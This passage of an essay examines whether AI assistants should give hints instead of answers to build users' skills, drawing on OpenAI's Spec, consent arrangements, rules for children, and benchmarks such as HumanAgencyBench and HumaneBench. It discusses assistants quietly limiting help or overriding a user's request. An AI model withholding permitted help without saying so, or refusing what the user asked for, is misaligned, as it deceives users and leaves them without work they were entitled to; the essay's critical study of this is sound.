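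OpenAI's rules on memory lead to a similar conclusion. According to Cornelißen, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and the model should answer fully and correctly when they ask how it used information about them. A model that gave someone shorter answers because it remembered they were a student, without saying so, would break the first rule immediately and the second once the student asked. The noise that Acemoglu and colleagues would add to AI advice raises the same problem if users don't know about it. A doctor who believes the advice is more precise than it is will give it too much weight.

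Then there is the practical objection that people can switch to another assistant.

The objection that users will switch assistants is more serious for the company than for users' skills. Suppose a third of users leave for an assistant that gives answers freely. They end up roughly where they were before, while the other two thirds still get whatever benefit the hints bring. Switching therefore reduces the overall benefit but doesn't cause a loss of skill, although the people who leave are probably those with the most to gain. The company, however, would lose a third of its users, and the competitor that gained them would have no reason to start giving hints instead of answers.

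### Telling people, asking them first, and treating children differently

An assistant can solve the honesty problem simply by saying that it is limiting its help, as in "I can see the bug. Do you want a hint or the fix?" This also removes most of the paternalism, because the user can get the answer by asking again. The exchange still takes a little time and mildly suggests that the user ought to try.

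An assistant that tells the user it will not fix the function is honest, but it still overrides the user, and honesty doesn't justify that. The user's consent, given in advance, is a better justification. People often want a limit at one moment and want it lifted at another, as many of the chess students did.

The new Spec contains a very similar case. 日本時事新聞 describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts placing the order without comment as a violation because it ignores the earlier request, and a flat refusal as a violation because it gives that request too much weight. The model should ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

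A user could make the same kind of arrangement about code: "For the rest of this course, don't fix my functions unless I've tried twice." If they later typed "fix this function" without having tried, the assistant would ask whether they meant to make an exception. They could say yes every time, but a well-timed reminder may help even when people can ignore it, as the feedback messages in the fraction experiment seem to have done.

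The arrangement only works if the model can distinguish lasting requests from temporary ones. Cornelißen notes that a request made in one context should not become a fixed preference unless the user says so. For example, someone who wrote "just give me a hint" while doing homework in March should not still get hints instead of answers at work in November.

The case for a firmer default is strongest for children. Adults already make children practise things they would rather skip, and few people think homework violates a 12-year-old's autonomy. A parent or school can consent on a child's behalf, as the schools in Sierra Leone did when they let researchers restrict pupils' accounts. England's standards expect something like this firmer default from products for schools, but they don't cover general chatbots that pupils use on their phones.

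OpenAI has a way to impose such a default. The Spec ranks its instructions by who can change them, and 日本時事新聞 reports that in one rank, OpenAI sets rules according to the setting or the user's age, and neither developers nor users can change them. The Spec also has a section on users aged 13 to 17, but it comes under the value of minimising harm, and the addition the article mentions is about involving a trusted adult where safety is at stake. OpenAI could add a rule that the model gives hints first when helping with schoolwork.

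To follow such a rule, the model would have to recognise schoolwork, because a 14-year-old who asks how to reset a phone should get a direct answer. It would also need the user's age. If the company estimates age from how people write, some adults will get hints they didn't ask for, perhaps including adults who are just learning to write in English. They would need a quick way to correct the mistake, but teenagers would soon find it and could use it to avoid the hints.

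### Grading the replies

OpenAI concedes that its models don't fully follow the Spec, so their actual behaviour needs checking. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests for six kinds of behaviour that support people's control over their own lives, including encouraging learning, asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user.

The researchers had language models write and screen many simulated requests, and kept 500 for each behaviour. They gave these requests to 20 assistants, and another model graded every reply against a written rubric. In the learning test, the simulated users show some interest in understanding the subject. An assistant does well if it helps them work towards the answer, and loses marks if it just gives them the answer.

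Overall, they found low to moderate support for human agency, which varied widely by developer and behaviour. Anthropic's models scored best across the six behaviours combined but worst at avoiding attempts to influence users' values, so a company can't assume that a model that does well on one behaviour will do well on the others. More capable models were not consistently better. The assistants they tested are now several generations old, so the ranking is out of date, though the method may still be useful.

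A group called Building Humane Technology released HumaneBench, a slightly newer test, in November 2025. It tests each model on 800 scenarios under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to put the user's wellbeing first, and instructions to disregard it. The group reported that even with no special instructions, models often encouraged dependence over building skills. Scores rose when the instructions favoured wellbeing, and many models behaved much worse when told to disregard it. A score therefore applies to a model only under the instructions used in the test, and a company that builds a homework app on a high-scoring model can make it behave worse by adding one paragraph of instructions.

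These tests are quick and inexpensive to run, and they can detect when a model does a learner's work without being asked. They also work well for checking the rules themselves. An evaluator could send "fix this function" with each of the contexts above and count how often a GPT model offers the student a choice or lectures the engineer.

A grader awards the marks when the assistant offers to work through the problem together, whether or not the student gets better at debugging. The student may reply "just fix it" or close the window. If nine students in ten did that, the assistant could score nearly 100 percent while only one in ten got any extra practice. The simulated users also make the assistant's task easier because they show an interest in learning, which real people often don't.

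The experiments on people give more specific reasons for doubt. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey would have scored well on any test of this kind, but its pupils did no better in the exam than pupils with textbooks. The lung-scan software would have scored badly because it showed its estimate at once, with no questions for the trainees, yet trainees who had used it were better at reading later scans unaided. So the score on such a test doesn't establish whether a system will improve unaided performance.

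Researchers could test how far the scores can be trusted by randomly assigning learners to assistants with different scores and later testing everyone without AI. Ideally, they would use one model with several sets of instructions, so that, unlike in the Turkish trial, the quality of its content stayed the same and only how readily it gave answers varied. They would need a fair number of versions, because with only four, the order of the scores would match the order of the learners' results by chance one time in 24.
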